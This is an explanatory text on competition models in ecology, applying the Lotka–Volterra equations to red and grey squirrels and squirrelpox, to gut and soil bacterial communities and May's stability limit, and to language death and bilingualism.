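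### Competition for seeds

Both species live largely on tree seeds. In broadleaved woods, greys have an advantage because they digest acorns much better than reds do, and they dig up and eat seeds that reds have buried for the winter. A red female that is underweight after winter is less likely to breed.

Competition from grey squirrels mainly affects young red squirrels. In 2004 John Gurnell, Luc Wauters and colleagues compared woods that held only reds with woods that held both species, in England and northern Italy. Adult reds stayed in the shared woods about as long as in the red-only woods, with some losses in summer in broadleaved woods. But the more greys there were, the fewer young reds joined the population.

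In the competition equations, let reds be species 1 and greys species 2. Tompkins, White and Boots (2003), in *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease*, used an α12 of 1.65 and an α21 of 0.61, so one grey holds back reds as much as 1.65 reds would. Their product is almost exactly 1, as expected for two species that share one food. A mixed, mostly broadleaved wood supports about 80 greys per square kilometre, which are equivalent to 132 reds. Even the pinewoods at Formby, on the Merseyside coast, support only about 90 reds per square kilometre. Reds therefore fail the invasion criterion, while greys meet it easily because 90 reds are equivalent to only 55 greys.

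The equations therefore predict exclusion, but this kind of competition for food is slow. Even if greys stopped reds from breeding, the reds would disappear only as fast as the adults died. In the models, the natural death rate is 0.4 a year, which removes about a third of the animals annually. After four years a fifth of the reds would be left, and a thousandfold decline would take 17 years. In Cumbria, in north-west England, the two species typically overlapped for only three or four years before the reds were gone.

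### Adding movement to the equations

The ordinary equations have no map, so they cannot predict how quickly an invader crosses a country. Okubo and colleagues (1989), in *On the spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain*, added movement. For greys along a line, the equation becomes

∂N2/∂t = D ∂²N2/∂x² + r2N2(1 − (N2 + α21N1)/K2)

The new term treats squirrels as wandering at random, so that on balance they leave crowded places for emptier ones, and D measures how far they wander. A population that grows and wanders in this way spreads as a wave with a steady speed. If the land ahead is empty of competitors, the speed is 2√(r2D). If reds fill it, the first greys to arrive grow more slowly, and the speed falls to

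2√(r2D(1 − α21K1/K2))

The expression in the inner brackets is positive only if greys meet the invasion criterion, so a species can spread across a country only if it can invade a single wood. With the coefficients above and 90 reds per square kilometre everywhere, reds would slow the greys' spread by a little under half.

Okubo and colleagues estimated their parameters from field data, and their model predicted a wave of greys about as fast as the observed one. They suggested that competition alone could account for the disappearance of reds over large regions. The matching speed is weaker evidence for this than it seems because, as they noted, greys would spread in much the same way with no competitor present. If people carried greys from Hampshire to Aberdeen, human transport also accounted for part of the observed speed.

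### Squirrelpox

Many greys carry squirrelpox virus, which seldom harms them. In reds it causes blisters and sores around the eyes, mouth and paws, and most infected animals die within about two weeks. Biologists knew of the virus before 2003 but did not consider it a major cause of the reds' decline, because they rarely saw a sick red.

Tompkins and colleagues added the virus to the competition equations. They divided reds into healthy (S) and infected (I), and greys into healthy, infected and immune. For reds the disease part of the model is

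dS/dt = births − βS(I + IG) − 0.4S

dI/dt = βS(I + IG) − 0.4I − 26I

where IG is the number of infected greys per square kilometre and β measures how easily the virus passes between animals. Competition with greys reduces the births. The 26 is the yearly death rate from the disease, equivalent to an average survival of two weeks.

A model of competition alone could not reproduce how fast red squirrels had disappeared in Norfolk, but a model that included both competition and the squirrelpox virus could. The combined model also explained why sick reds are so hard to find. If squirrelpox killed a third of a red population over a year, only a little over 1% of the animals would be ill on an average day.

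Field evidence also suggests that disease contributes to the decline of red squirrels. *Disease threats posed by alien species* reports that red populations declined 17 to 25 times faster in regions where greys carried the virus than where they did not. Those regions may differ in other ways, such as the kind of woodland, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the disease.

Howell, White and colleagues (2024), in *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion*, updated the model with two better sets of data. One came from Formby, where people control greys to keep them out. A 2008 outbreak cut the reds there by 90% (80% according to Lancashire Wildlife Trust's *Reds at Risk*), after which the virus died out and the reds recovered to their former density. From the size of the crash, the team estimated β among reds at 0.82 square kilometres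 a year. At that value, an infected red passes the virus to more than one other only above 32 healthy reds per square kilometre, which is why the virus could not persist among the survivors.

The other data came from greys trapped every month in a garden in Cheshire. About 80% had antibodies and 25% were carrying the virus at any one time, ten times the level in the 2003 model, because greys catch it repeatedly. The updated model still gave the old one's main result, that reds disappear considerably faster with the virus than without it.

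Grey squirrels have lived in Piedmont, in northern Italy, since 1948, when someone released a few near Turin. Researchers have not found squirrelpox there, yet red squirrels have disappeared from most of the area that greys occupy. Competition is therefore enough to exclude reds, at least in broadleaved woods, and in Britain the virus mainly determines how quickly they disappear.

A competition coefficient does not represent the effect of a virus well. In the equations, the harm that greys do to reds is proportional to the number of greys, but one infected grey can start an epidemic that reds then spread among themselves. Reds can therefore lose 90% of their numbers even when there are very few greys.

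### When the harm runs mostly one way

Ecologists call competition asymmetric when one species harms the other much more than it is harmed. Food competition between the squirrels is moderately asymmetric, with coefficients of 1.65 and 0.61. Competition between Gause's *Stylonychia* and *Paramecium* was much more asymmetric, at 5.5 and 0.12. Squirrelpox is close to pure amensalism because it kills reds but does greys almost no harm.

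As α21 approaches zero, the outcome depends only on whether the red squirrel (species 1) can withstand competition from the grey (species 2). Reds disappear if α12K2, the carrying capacity of greys multiplied by each grey's competitive effect on reds, exceeds K1, the carrying capacity of reds. Founder control cannot occur because greys can always invade, so the number of reds in a wood at the start does not affect the outcome.

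The comparison also implies that the weaker species can survive without getting any better at competing, as long as it has a place where the stronger one is scarce. In a 1961 paper, the American ecologist Joseph Connell demonstrated this with barnacles on a Scottish shore. Adult *Chthamalus* barnacles lived near the top of the shore, and the larger *Balanus* lived below them. Young *Chthamalus* also settled lower down, but few survived there. Connell cleared *Balanus* away from some of them and left others crowded. Where he cleared it, *Chthamalus* survived well, even at levels where it normally died. Elsewhere *Balanus* grew over the smaller barnacles, prised them off the rock or crushed them, while *Chthamalus* did little to *Balanus*. *Chthamalus* kept the top of the shore because it tolerates drying out and *Balanus* does not. In the equations, K2 is close to zero there, so even a small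 K1 is enough for *Chthamalus* to persist.

Conifer forests provide a refuge for red squirrels. Their small seeds support few squirrels of either species, but suit greys much less than reds. If a spruce plantation supports only 20 reds per square kilometre, the reds can persist as long as there are fewer than about 12 greys per square kilometre. Bryce, Johnson and MacDonald (2003), in *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues*, note that some reds have lived alongside greys for long periods in mainly coniferous forest, including their study site, Craigvinean in Scotland. Conifer forests protect reds less well from the squirrelpox virus, which needs only occasional contact between the species to spread.

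One-sided competition is common. John Lawton and Michael Hassell reviewed published studies of competing insects in 1981 and found that strongly asymmetric cases outnumbered balanced ones. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since a weak effect is easy to miss in a small experiment and may be recorded as no effect. Still, the textbook picture of two rivals that limit each other about equally seems to describe a minority of insect pairs.

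### Culling and pine martens

Each proposal for saving red squirrels changes a term in the competition equations. Culling, predators and contraceptives reduce the number of greys, a vaccine would reduce the harm each grey does, and planting conifers raises the reds' carrying capacity relative to the greys'.

Culling adds a loss term to the equation for greys. With the figures above, reds could invade a broadleaved wood once greys fell below 55 per square kilometre, assuming the wood would support as many reds as Formby does. The grey population can grow at a rate of up to 0.8 a year, so keeping it at that density means removing about 14 greys per square kilometre every year for as long as reds are to be conserved there. The virus makes this harder. According to *Disease threats posed by alien species*, stopping the decline of reds in Cumbria would take an effective kill of more than 60% of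 the greys.

Greys are easier to eradicate on islands because few arrive to replace those killed. On Anglesey an 18-year cull eliminated them by 2013. Conservationists released captive-bred reds to reinforce the few that remained, and by 2015 there were about 700. Shuttleworth, Robinson and Sheehy (2025), in *Red squirrel conservation*, report that lone greys kept crossing from the mainland and trappers removed them. A grey reported in January 2024 turned out to belong to a small breeding population in the south of the island. Trappers caught 16 greys between April and August, including four females that had bred, and at least two were still at large at the time of writing. Reds entered the traps 103 times, which slowed the work. None of the ten greys tested had squirrelpox antibodies, compared with 16 of 17 on the mainland, so the new arrivals had apparently not brought the virus.

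On the mainland, culling has to continue indefinitely. When Covid restrictions stopped it in southern Scotland from March to June 2020, greys noticeably increased in places that volunteers had cleared. At Muff Glen in Northern Ireland, volunteers kill about 40 greys a year to protect around ten reds. Sustained control does work, and the *Grey squirrel policy statement* credits it with stopping the decline of the reds' range in northern England. In Bell's simulations of the Formby area, culling greys could prevent them from replacing reds but could not prevent periodic outbreaks of squirrelpox.

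Pine martens, native predators that people nearly wiped out in Britain, may help control grey squirrels at no cost. In 2018 Emma Sheehy and colleagues reported that in Scotland greys were scarcer, and reds more widespread, where martens were more active. Martens eat both squirrels but seem to catch greys more often, perhaps because greys are heavier and spend more time on the ground. Because the study compared different places, martens might simply prefer woods that suit reds. But greys have also retreated in Ireland as martens returned, which makes that explanation less likely. Forestry England, which manages the public forests, is now monitoring whether martens released in the Forest of Dean have the same effect.

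### Vaccines, contraceptives and the bill

Scientists at the Moredun Research Institute in Scotland weakened the squirrelpox virus to make a vaccine. In trials in 2012 and 2013 it kept reds alive when they were later exposed to the full-strength virus, but it also gave them skin sores, and the money ran out before anyone could fix that. Reds may be able to become immune, since *Poxviral disease in red squirrels Sciurus vulgaris in the UK* (2008) reports eight young wild reds that apparently survived infection. A petition with more than 10,000 signatures led the Welsh government to promise a feasibility review, but by the end of June 2025 it had not yet invited bids for the work. A vaccine would slow the replacement of reds but, judging by Italy, would not stop it in broadleaved woods.

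The contraceptive is closer to being ready. Government scientists are developing a version that greys would eat from a hopper designed to keep other animals out, and ShootingUK reported in October 2026 that it was still five years away. It would reduce competition slowly, because treated greys would go on competing with reds until they died.

Natural England's *England Red Squirrel Recovery Strategy* (Walsh, 2026) compared 18 options using a model that projected 25 years ahead. Doing nothing, continuing as now, and replacing culling with contraceptives alone all left a high chance that red squirrels would disappear from mainland England. Suppressing greys across the whole country gave reds the best chance, but the report predicted high costs, poor public support and harm to other animals. Walsh writes that regional schemes, which combine local culling with moving reds into cleared woods,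 can protect reds about as well in the long term and cost less.

Future Timeline (2026), a website about future trends, puts the cost of national suppression at more than £500 million a year. Grey squirrels cost woodland owners in England and Wales an estimated £37 million a year, including the £14.1 million people already spend on controlling them. National suppression would be a very poor investment on timber grounds alone, so the case for it must depend on the value of having red squirrels.

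Actual spending is far lower. *Squirrels* (Creagh, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says the government pays landowners £60 a hectare to control greys. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrel control payments* (2026) reports that the government had paid £95,965 since March and had committed £755,655 a year. At £60 a hectare, the annual commitment covers about 12,600 hectares, or roughly 1% of England's woodland. *England's red squirrels on the brink of extinction* (Hodson, 2026) reports £4.86 million of lottery money for a five-year project in northern England and southern Scotland, which includes trials of fertility control.

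## Gut bacteria: competition among many species at once

Red squirrels in Britain have one main competitor, but a bacterium in the human gut lives among hundreds of other species. The competition equations extend to any number of them. With S species, each species i has its own growth rate ri, carrying capacity Ki and equation:

dNi/dt = riNi(1 − (Ni + Σ αijNj)/Ki)

Here Σ stands for the sum of αijNj over all the other species j. These are the generalized Lotka–Volterra equations. Their coefficients form the interaction matrix, a square table with one row and one column per species. A species' row shows how much each of the others holds it back, and its column shows how much it holds back each of them. A negative coefficient means that one species helps another, as when one bacterium releases a substance that another eats. Ten species have 90 coefficients, and a hundred have 9,900.

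The invasion criterion also applies to many species. A few individuals of species i can increase if Ki exceeds the sum of αijNj over the resident species, where Nj is the equilibrium abundance of resident species j.

### How a third species changes the result

A result that holds for two species may not hold with a third. In this invented community, every species has a carrying capacity of 100.

| | Effect of species 1 | Effect of species 2 | Effect of species 3 |
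|---|---|---|---|
| On species 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| On species 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| On species 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without species 3, species 2 excludes species 1. A few of species 1 among 100 of species 2 face as much competition as from 120 of their own species, while a few of species 2 among 100 of species 1 face only as much as from 30. But species 3 competes strongly with species 2 and hardly at all with species 1. Species 2 and 3 alone settle at 62.5 each, which reduces the competition facing species 1 to the equivalent of 81 of its own species, so it can invade. The three species then settle at about 33, 50 and 67. Species 3 therefore benefits species 1 overall by suppressing species 2, even though it also competes with species 1 directly.

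A third species can also eliminate one of two species that would otherwise coexist, for example when one species' diet lies between those of the other two. Suppose each species has a carrying capacity of 100, and the competition coefficients are 0.7 between species 2 and each of the others but only 0.2 between species 1 and 3. Any two of these species can coexist. When all three are together, species 1 and 3 reach about 83 each. Their combined effect on species 2 equals that of about 117 of its own members, which exceeds its carrying capacity, so it disappears.

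### Rock, paper, scissors

Three species could form a loop in which species 1 excludes species 2, species 2 excludes species 3, and species 3 excludes species 1. Bacteria could do this if one strain made a poison, a second was immune to the poison and grew faster than the first because it didn't make any, and a third was sensitive to the poison but grew faster than the second.

Three species may all coexist even if no two of them can coexist alone, when the first excludes the second, the second excludes the third, and the third excludes the first. For example, if each has a carrying capacity of 100 and the same growth rate, and in each pair the winner's effect on the loser is 1.3 and the loser's effect on the winner is 0.5, the three populations settle at about 36 each.

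The balance is stable because the two coefficients add up to less than 2. If the winner's effect is 1.7, the sum is 2.2 and the balance is unstable. Species 3 replaces species 1, species 2 replaces species 3, and species 1 replaces species 2, much as the plankton did in Huisman and Weissing's simulation. Each round takes longer than the last and leaves the rare species rarer, until one dies out by chance. One of the remaining two then excludes the other.

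Loops seem to be uncommon in laboratory communities of many species. If a coin toss decided each of the three contests in a trio, two of the eight possible results, or 25%, would be loops. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) cites experiments in which at most 0.3% of trios were loops. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* (Wright and Vetsigian, 2016) reports none among a set of antibiotic-producing bacteria, in which founder control was common.

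### May's limit

Even if all the species can coexist, a small disturbance might end their coexistence. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), Robert May calculated when this should happen.

May started from a balance point at which all S species are present. Left to itself, each species would return to its balance number at a rate he set to 1. He then let a share C of the pairs interact and drew the strength of each effect at random, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. In a large community, the slowest disturbance to die out changes at a rate of about

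−1 + σ√(SC)

If this is positive, the disturbance grows. Each species is affected by about SC others. Because these effects are random, they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only as the square root of their number. Once that strength exceeds 1, it outweighs each species' tendency to return to equilibrium, and the community is almost surely unstable.

With 100 species and C = 0.1, each species interacts with about ten others, so σ must stay below 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 400 species and the same C, σ must stay below about 0.16.

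According to *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024), ecologists before the 1970s believed diversity made ecosystems more stable. May took his method from nuclear physics, where Eugene Wigner had used large random matrices in place of the unknown details of a uranium nucleus. May concluded that ecologists should look for the "devious strategies" that keep natural systems stable.

Real communities are not random; food webs and plant–pollinator networks, for example, are highly structured. This limits how far May's result applies to nature, but it also supports his advice to look for the structure that keeps real communities stable. The objection matters less for microbes, for which Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi consider random coefficients a reasonable first approximation.

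A more serious objection is that May assumed a balance point with all the species present. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) credits Roberts with noticing soon afterwards that May's argument does not show that such a point exists. In the example where species 2 disappears, the calculated three-species balance point has −91 of species 2, which is impossible.

*The effect of population abundances on the stability of large random ecosystems* (2017) reports that if a large random Lotka–Volterra community has an equilibrium with every species present, that equilibrium is very likely to be stable. Species should therefore go extinct before the community becomes unstable. The paper also found that unequal abundances did not make a large stable community unstable, and so rejects the criticism that May was wrong to make all species equally abundant.

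*Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) points out that species in an unstable community can persist while their numbers keep changing, as the plankton in the container of Baltic water did. May's formula also applies only to very large communities. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi found that simulated communities of moderate size could be stable under stronger competition than a version of May's limit allows. Thorne (2026) reworks May's argument without random matrices and disputes its broad conclusion.

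### Antibiotics and Clostridium difficile in mice

The bacterium *Clostridium difficile* can cause severe gut infections, often after antibiotics have killed much of the normal gut community. Stein, Bucci and colleagues (2013), in *Ecological Modeling from Time-Series Inference*, used the generalized equations to study how antibiotics lead to these infections. Their data came from an earlier experiment with three groups of mice. The first group received *C. difficile* spores, the second received a single dose of the antibiotic clindamycin, and the third received clindamycin and then spores a day later.

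The mice that received only *C. difficile* spores stayed healthy. Clindamycin reduced more than 90% of the original species to undetectable levels, and diversity had not recovered after 28 days. *C. difficile* colonized the mice that received both clindamycin and spores, and 40% of them died.

Stein and colleagues sorted the bacteria into the ten most abundant genera, including the one containing *C. difficile*, and an eleventh group for the rest. They added a term for the antibiotic clindamycin to each equation. This gave them 143 numbers to estimate (11 growth rates, 121 interactions and 11 responses to clindamycin) from nine time courses with 86 time points in all. To avoid fitting noise, they used a method that penalizes large estimates.

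They then fitted the model to six time courses and predicted the other three from their starting mixtures and treatments. The rank correlation between predicted and measured abundances was 62%. The model predicted which groups would take over after clindamycin, but its predicted takeover came several days too late. This is a moderate success for so little data.

The model gave a different stable mixture for each treatment, and *C. difficile* was abundant only in the mice that received both. A single dose can therefore have a lasting effect, much as a head start does under founder control. But the communities were still changing when measurements ended, so some may have been recovering slowly.

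About 98% of the model's possible steady states were unstable. Such a high percentage is compatible with stable coexistence, because a steady state counts as unstable if a missing group could invade it. Even when two species coexist stably, three of their four steady states are unstable: the one with neither species and the two with only one.

The fitted coefficients also suggested why clindamycin helps *C. difficile*. The antibiotic suppressed *Coprobacillus*, which inhibits *Enterococcus*, and *Enterococcus* appeared to help *C. difficile*. Stein and colleagues did not claim that these effects were causal, and suggested testing them in mice with a chosen set of gut bacteria.

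### Predicting communities from pairs

Growing species in pairs gives much better estimates of the coefficients than measuring only a whole community. In *Deciphering microbial interactions in synthetic human gut microbiome communities* (2018), Venturelli, Carr and colleagues grew 12 human gut species alone and in all 66 possible pairs. A robot moved a twentieth of each culture into fresh medium about once a day for 72 hours, and the team measured the mix of species about every 12 hours. They fitted the generalized equations to these cultures, then used them to predict the full community and the 12 communities that each lacked one species.

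| Cultures used to fit the model | Median correlation with the larger communities |
|---|---|
| Single species | 0.53 |
| Single species, and pairs started at about 1:1 | 0.79 |
| All of these, and pairs started at 95:5 and 5:95 | 0.85 |

The pairwise data helped because species grew differently together than alone. *Faecalibacterium prausnitzii* grew poorly alone but was the second most abundant species in the full community, where five other species helped it grow. *Bacteroides vulgatus* grew well alone but stayed rare in the community.

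In eight of the 66 pairs, the mixture after 72 hours depended on the starting proportions, which looks like founder control. The fitted model put only one of these pairs in that regime, and only barely. In most of the others, the two species were slowly approaching the same mixture from either start. Three days was too short to distinguish this from founder control by counting, just as two weeks would be too short in the slow exclusion example.

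Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017), in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, tried a simpler method that uses only the outcome of each pairing. They grew eight species of soil bacteria in pairs and trios for five 48-hour cycles, diluting the cultures 1,500-fold after each cycle. Under their rule, the species that survive in a mixture can all coexist with each other in pairs, and any species that a survivor excludes in a pair dies out.

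The rule predicted survival in trios with about 90% accuracy. To do equally well for seven or eight species, the team also needed the trio results. The supplement to *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms* shows that the fitted Lotka–Volterra equations did no better than the rule, which may be partly due to poor estimates. One species barely grew alone, and one of its fitted coefficients was −15.75, an implausibly strong effect. The rule can also fail, as in the first invented community, where it would wrongly predict that species 1 dies out.

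Later experiments have also had mostly good results from pairs:

- *Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* reports that pairs predicted the outcome of 20 trios in the guts of living worms, whereas growth alone did not.
- Meroz, Tovi and colleagues (2021), in *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales*, followed 87 communities of two or three species for about 400 generations. The mixtures usually changed as the bacteria evolved, but the changes in trios matched those in pairs.
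- Rajewski (2026), in *Sourdough Starters Reveal a Recipe for Predicting Microbial Species Survival*, describes a model based on pairs that reliably predicted mixtures of up to nine species from sourdough.
- *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* (2025) reports a less successful case, in which pairs gave the wrong result for 8 of 36 three-species cultures. In all eight, yeast survived when it should have disappeared.

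Researchers can estimate the coefficients without mixing any species. van Leeuwen, Gadaleta and colleagues (2026), in *Environmentally mediated interactions predict community assembly and invasion success*, grew gut bacteria in medium that another species had already used, with its cells filtered out. Their model explained about half of the variation in species' proportions in mixtures of up to four. It also correctly predicted whether *Escherichia coli* or *Bacteroides ovatus* could invade in 13 test communities, although the team had to repeat one borderline case. These bacteria therefore seem to affect each other mainly through dissolved substances. Momeni, Xie and Shou, in *Lotka-Volterra pairwise modeling fails to capture diverse pairwise microbial interactions*, warn that a single form of equation can't represent every interaction between microbes.

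### Communities of incompatible pairs

In some stable laboratory communities, as many as 60 to 70% of species pairs cannot coexist on their own. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi asked whether the generalized equations could explain this without loops or effects that appear only among three species. They simulated pools of 80 species with random coefficients and found that, if competition was strong and varied enough, most stable communities contained pairs that could not coexist alone. In a community of ten species, such pairs could make up as much as about 60% of the total.

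The explanation is the same as in the first invented community, but the effect is repeated many times. One species may harm another directly but help it more by suppressing the other's remaining competitors. In the simulated communities with excluding pairs, about half of the net effects between species were positive.

This is compatible with Venturelli's good predictions, because her team used the measured strength of every interaction and not just the winner of each pair, so the equations included the indirect effects. However, small errors in the coefficients can matter a great deal when there are many strong interactions. In simulations with errors of about 10%, only half of the predicted sets of coexisting species were correct when the calculation could magnify errors fivefold, and 15% were correct when it could magnify them twentyfold.

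Pairwise results can also be misleading when species compete for only one nutrient. In *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource*, Manhart and Shakhnovich (2018) modelled strains that differ in how fast they grow and how long they take to start growing. In their model, a strain that wins every pairwise contest can still die out in a mixture.

### From stability to fluctuation

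In 2022 Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues tested the theory of large communities in the laboratory. According to MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?*, they assembled communities of 2 to 48 bacterial species. They added nutrients to strengthen competition, because the extra nutrients let the populations grow larger and change their surroundings more, for example by making them acidic.

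Communities with few species and weak competition kept all their species, with steady populations. With more species or stronger competition, some species died out and the rest stayed steady. With still more species or stronger competition, populations kept fluctuating. Extinction came before instability, as the objection to May's balance point suggests. The number of species and the strength of their interactions were enough to predict these changes, even without information about which species harmed which. The fluctuating communities tended to keep a larger share of their species.

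The 2017 paper on abundances had inferred that lasting fluctuations should be extremely rare in large random communities. Immigration is one likely reason for the difference. In a follow-up, Hu's team added a few cells of every species each day, so a species that was dying out could return.

The follow-up study, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (Hu, Barbier and colleagues, 2025), tested which communities a new species could enter. The team built 17 communities from 20 species each, let them develop for six days, then added an invader and waited six more. Eight communities fluctuated and nine were stable. Invaders succeeded in 8 of 61 attempts on the fluctuating communities (13%) and 1 of 60 on the stable ones (1.7%). With only nine successes in total, the size of the difference is uncertain.

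Competition had a clearer effect. When nutrients were scarce, and competition therefore weak, 56% of invasions succeeded, compared with 7% when nutrients were plentiful. Reducing the pool from 20 species to 12 raised the success rate with scarce nutrients to 85%. The best predictor of success was the share of the original species that had survived, which makes sense if an invader is much like one more species from the pool. Growth rate alone predicted success poorly, and the fastest-growing invader, a *Bacillus*, succeeded in only 2 of 37 attempts.

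Strong competition can also give a community several possible outcomes. *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms* reports an experiment with about 100 bacterial communities, each started from several different mixtures. With few species and weak competition, a community reached the same state from every start. With more species and stronger competition, it could end in different states, some steady and some fluctuating. Part of the difference was due to pH, since some communities turned acidic and others alkaline.

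*Increased nutrient diversity can induce loss of microbial diversity* (2026) describes an experiment that grew 14 strains in every possible pair on 1, 8 or 16 nutrients. Competition grew stronger and coexistence rarer as the number of nutrients rose, although more nutrients might be expected to make room for more species. The number of resources therefore does not predict how many species will coexist if each species can use most of them.

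## Languages and technologies that compete for users

Researchers have applied the competition equations to languages and technologies, although people can switch between competitors and organisms cannot change species. A person can give up Welsh for English, or one make of phone for another, and many people use both.

### Switching and reproducing

A language can decline without any deaths when its speakers switch to a competing language, which gains a speaker with each switch, whereas red squirrels decline when too few young replace the adults.

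*The possibility of coexistence and co-development in language competition* adds switching to the competition equations as a separate term. Without its terms for geographical spread, the equation for language 1 is

dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − (N1 + α12N2)/K1) + c1N1N2

where c1 is positive if language 1 gains speakers from switching and negative if it loses them. The equation for language 2 has the same form.

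Suppose two languages each have a carrying capacity of 100,000 speakers, a growth rate of 2% a year and a competition coefficient of 0.5 on the other. If no speakers switch languages, the two coexist, and language 2 grows by 1% a year when it is rare and language 1 is at its carrying capacity. If 1.2% of language 2's speakers switch to language 1 each year under those conditions, language 2 instead shrinks by 0.2% a year and eventually disappears.

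Raising α21 from 0.5 to 1.1, with no switching, would cause the same decline. The effects of switching and competition are both proportional to N1 times N2, so speaker counts alone cannot distinguish them. A researcher also needs records of births, deaths and migration to know whether a language is losing speakers to its rival or failing to replace those who die. For the same reason, equations fitted to users who switch do not reliably describe software that copies itself.

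### One language or the other

Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz left births and deaths out altogether. In *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003), they assumed a population of fixed size in which everyone speaks either language X or language Y:

dx/dt = c[(1 − x)x^a s − x(1 − x)^a(1 − s)]

Here x is the share of people who speak X. The status s, between 0 and 1, represents the social and economic opportunities that X offers its speakers, and Y has a status of 1 − s. The exponent a sets how strongly a language's size attracts people, and c sets the speed of change. The first term is the rate at which people switch from Y to X, and the second is the rate at which they switch from X to Y.

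Take a status of 0.6 for X and an exponent of 1.31. If 10% of people speak X, it gains 0.026c a year and loses 0.035c, so it declines. If 30% speak it, it gains 0.087c and loses 0.075c, so it grows. Gains and losses balance where

x/(1 − x) = ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a − 1))

which gives a share of about 21%. Language X takes over once it has more than that, and otherwise it disappears. Neither language can grow from small numbers, so this is founder control, as in Park's beetles.

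Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records from 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, including records of the decline of Quechua, Scottish Gaelic and Welsh. Where they had only one census, they inferred earlier numbers from speakers' ages. For Quechua they also used the share of Catholic masses offered in the language. The exponent averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and they were surprised that it varied so little between cultures.

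The variation still matters because the outcome depends on whether the exponent is above or below 1. At exactly 1, the equation becomes logistic growth with a growth rate of c(2s − 1), and the language with higher status wins from any starting share above zero. Above 1, there is founder control, so the winner depends on the starting shares. Below 1, the two languages coexist stably. For a language with a status of 0.6, the share of speakers it must exceed to win is 21% at the average exponent, 0.1% at one standard deviation below the average, and 33% at one standard deviation above.

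Isern and Fort (2014), in *Language extinction and linguistic fronts*, examined the best fit for each place separately. For Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, the exponent was 1.98 and the status of Spanish was 0.74. These values imply that Spanish speakers would have learned Quechua wherever more than about 75% of people spoke it, but Spanish replaced Quechua. For Wales as a whole, the exponent was 0.92, which implies that Welsh speakers would settle at about 3% of the population. Isern and Fort considered this outcome historically unreasonable without segregation or language policies.

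Isern and Fort proposed a model in which people shift only towards the high-status language. It fitted the same declines and, with random movement added, gave a good estimate of how fast Welsh had retreated geographically. But it assumes that the minority language will disappear, so it cannot predict whether one will.

Abrams and Strogatz also argued, too strongly, that two languages cannot coexist stably under any smooth rule in which a language attracts more people as its numbers and status rise, and attracts nobody if it has no speakers or no status. Suppose people switch to X at a rate proportional to sx/(1 + x), and to Y by the matching rule. This meets all their conditions, but each extra speaker adds less to a language's attraction than the one before. If X has a status of 0.6, it settles at 80% and Y at 20%, provided both have speakers at the start. Their result therefore depends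 on attraction rising more than proportionally with the number of speakers, as it does when the exponent is above 1.

### People who speak both

The equation does not include bilingual people, although most speakers of Welsh and Gaelic today also speak English. Abrams and Strogatz acknowledged that bilingual societies exist but thought that most had formed recently, when separate communities began to mix.

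Mira and Paredes (2005), in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, offered Galicia, in north-west Spain, as a counterexample. Most people there spoke both Galician and Castilian Spanish, and minorities spoke only one. The two languages are so similar that a speaker of one can easily learn the other. Mira and Paredes therefore added a bilingual group and a similarity parameter, k. Of the people who take up the other language, a share k become bilingual, and the rest abandon their original language. They found that above some minimum similarity the bilingual group lasts, and the lower-status language survives in it.

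They fitted the model to data from before 1978, when political support began to raise the status of Galician, and estimated an exponent of 1.50, a status of 0.26 for Galician and a similarity of 0.80. With that exponent and status, their equations allow lasting coexistence only if the similarity is at least about 0.86, so Galician disappears under the fitted values. If the similarity were 0.90, the population could settle at about 64% bilingual, 34% speaking only Castilian and 2% speaking only Galician. Even then, Galician would be lost if the share of people who spoke only Castilian ever exceeded about 90%. The data do not show that Galicia had reached lasting coexistence.

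Geography can also protect a minority language. Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, describe simulations of a language with a status of 0.45 against a rival with 0.55. When its speakers were concentrated in a small region, the language spread and eliminated the rival, but when they were scattered, it died out. A compact community can locally exceed the share of speakers a language needs to win, even if the language is rare in the country as a whole. Both languages survived when mountains or water limited movement.

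Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism*, compared models with and without bilinguals in six cases. In Sutherland, in the Scottish Highlands, the estimated rate at which Gaelic-only speakers became English-only speakers was 0.011 with bilinguals in the model and 0.150 without them. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that bilingualism slows the loss of a language. This is weak evidence, because a model without a bilingual group counts everyone who passed through bilingualism as switching directly. The paper also cites an earlier model by Kandler that adds population growth and geographical spread.

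Their result for the United States shows how migration can look like language switching. They estimated a higher rate of shift from speaking only English to speaking only Spanish (0.172) than in the other direction (0.107). Immigration is a more likely explanation than the one they suggested, that policies had encouraged people to learn Spanish. The model follows only the share of people in each group, so it treats Spanish speakers who arrive from abroad as residents who changed language.

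### Welsh and Gaelic in the census

The Abrams–Strogatz equation can also give the status a minority language would need to grow. The table, calculated here with an exponent of 1.31, uses recent census figures and counts everyone who can speak the minority language as one of its speakers.

| Place | Share able to speak the language | Status above which it would grow |
|---|---|---|
| Gwynedd (Welsh, 2021) | 64.4% | 0.45 |
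| Western Isles (Gaelic, 2022) | 45% | 0.52 |
| All of Wales (Welsh, 2021) | 17.8% | 0.62 |
| Blaenau Gwent (Welsh, 2021) | 6.2% | 0.70 |

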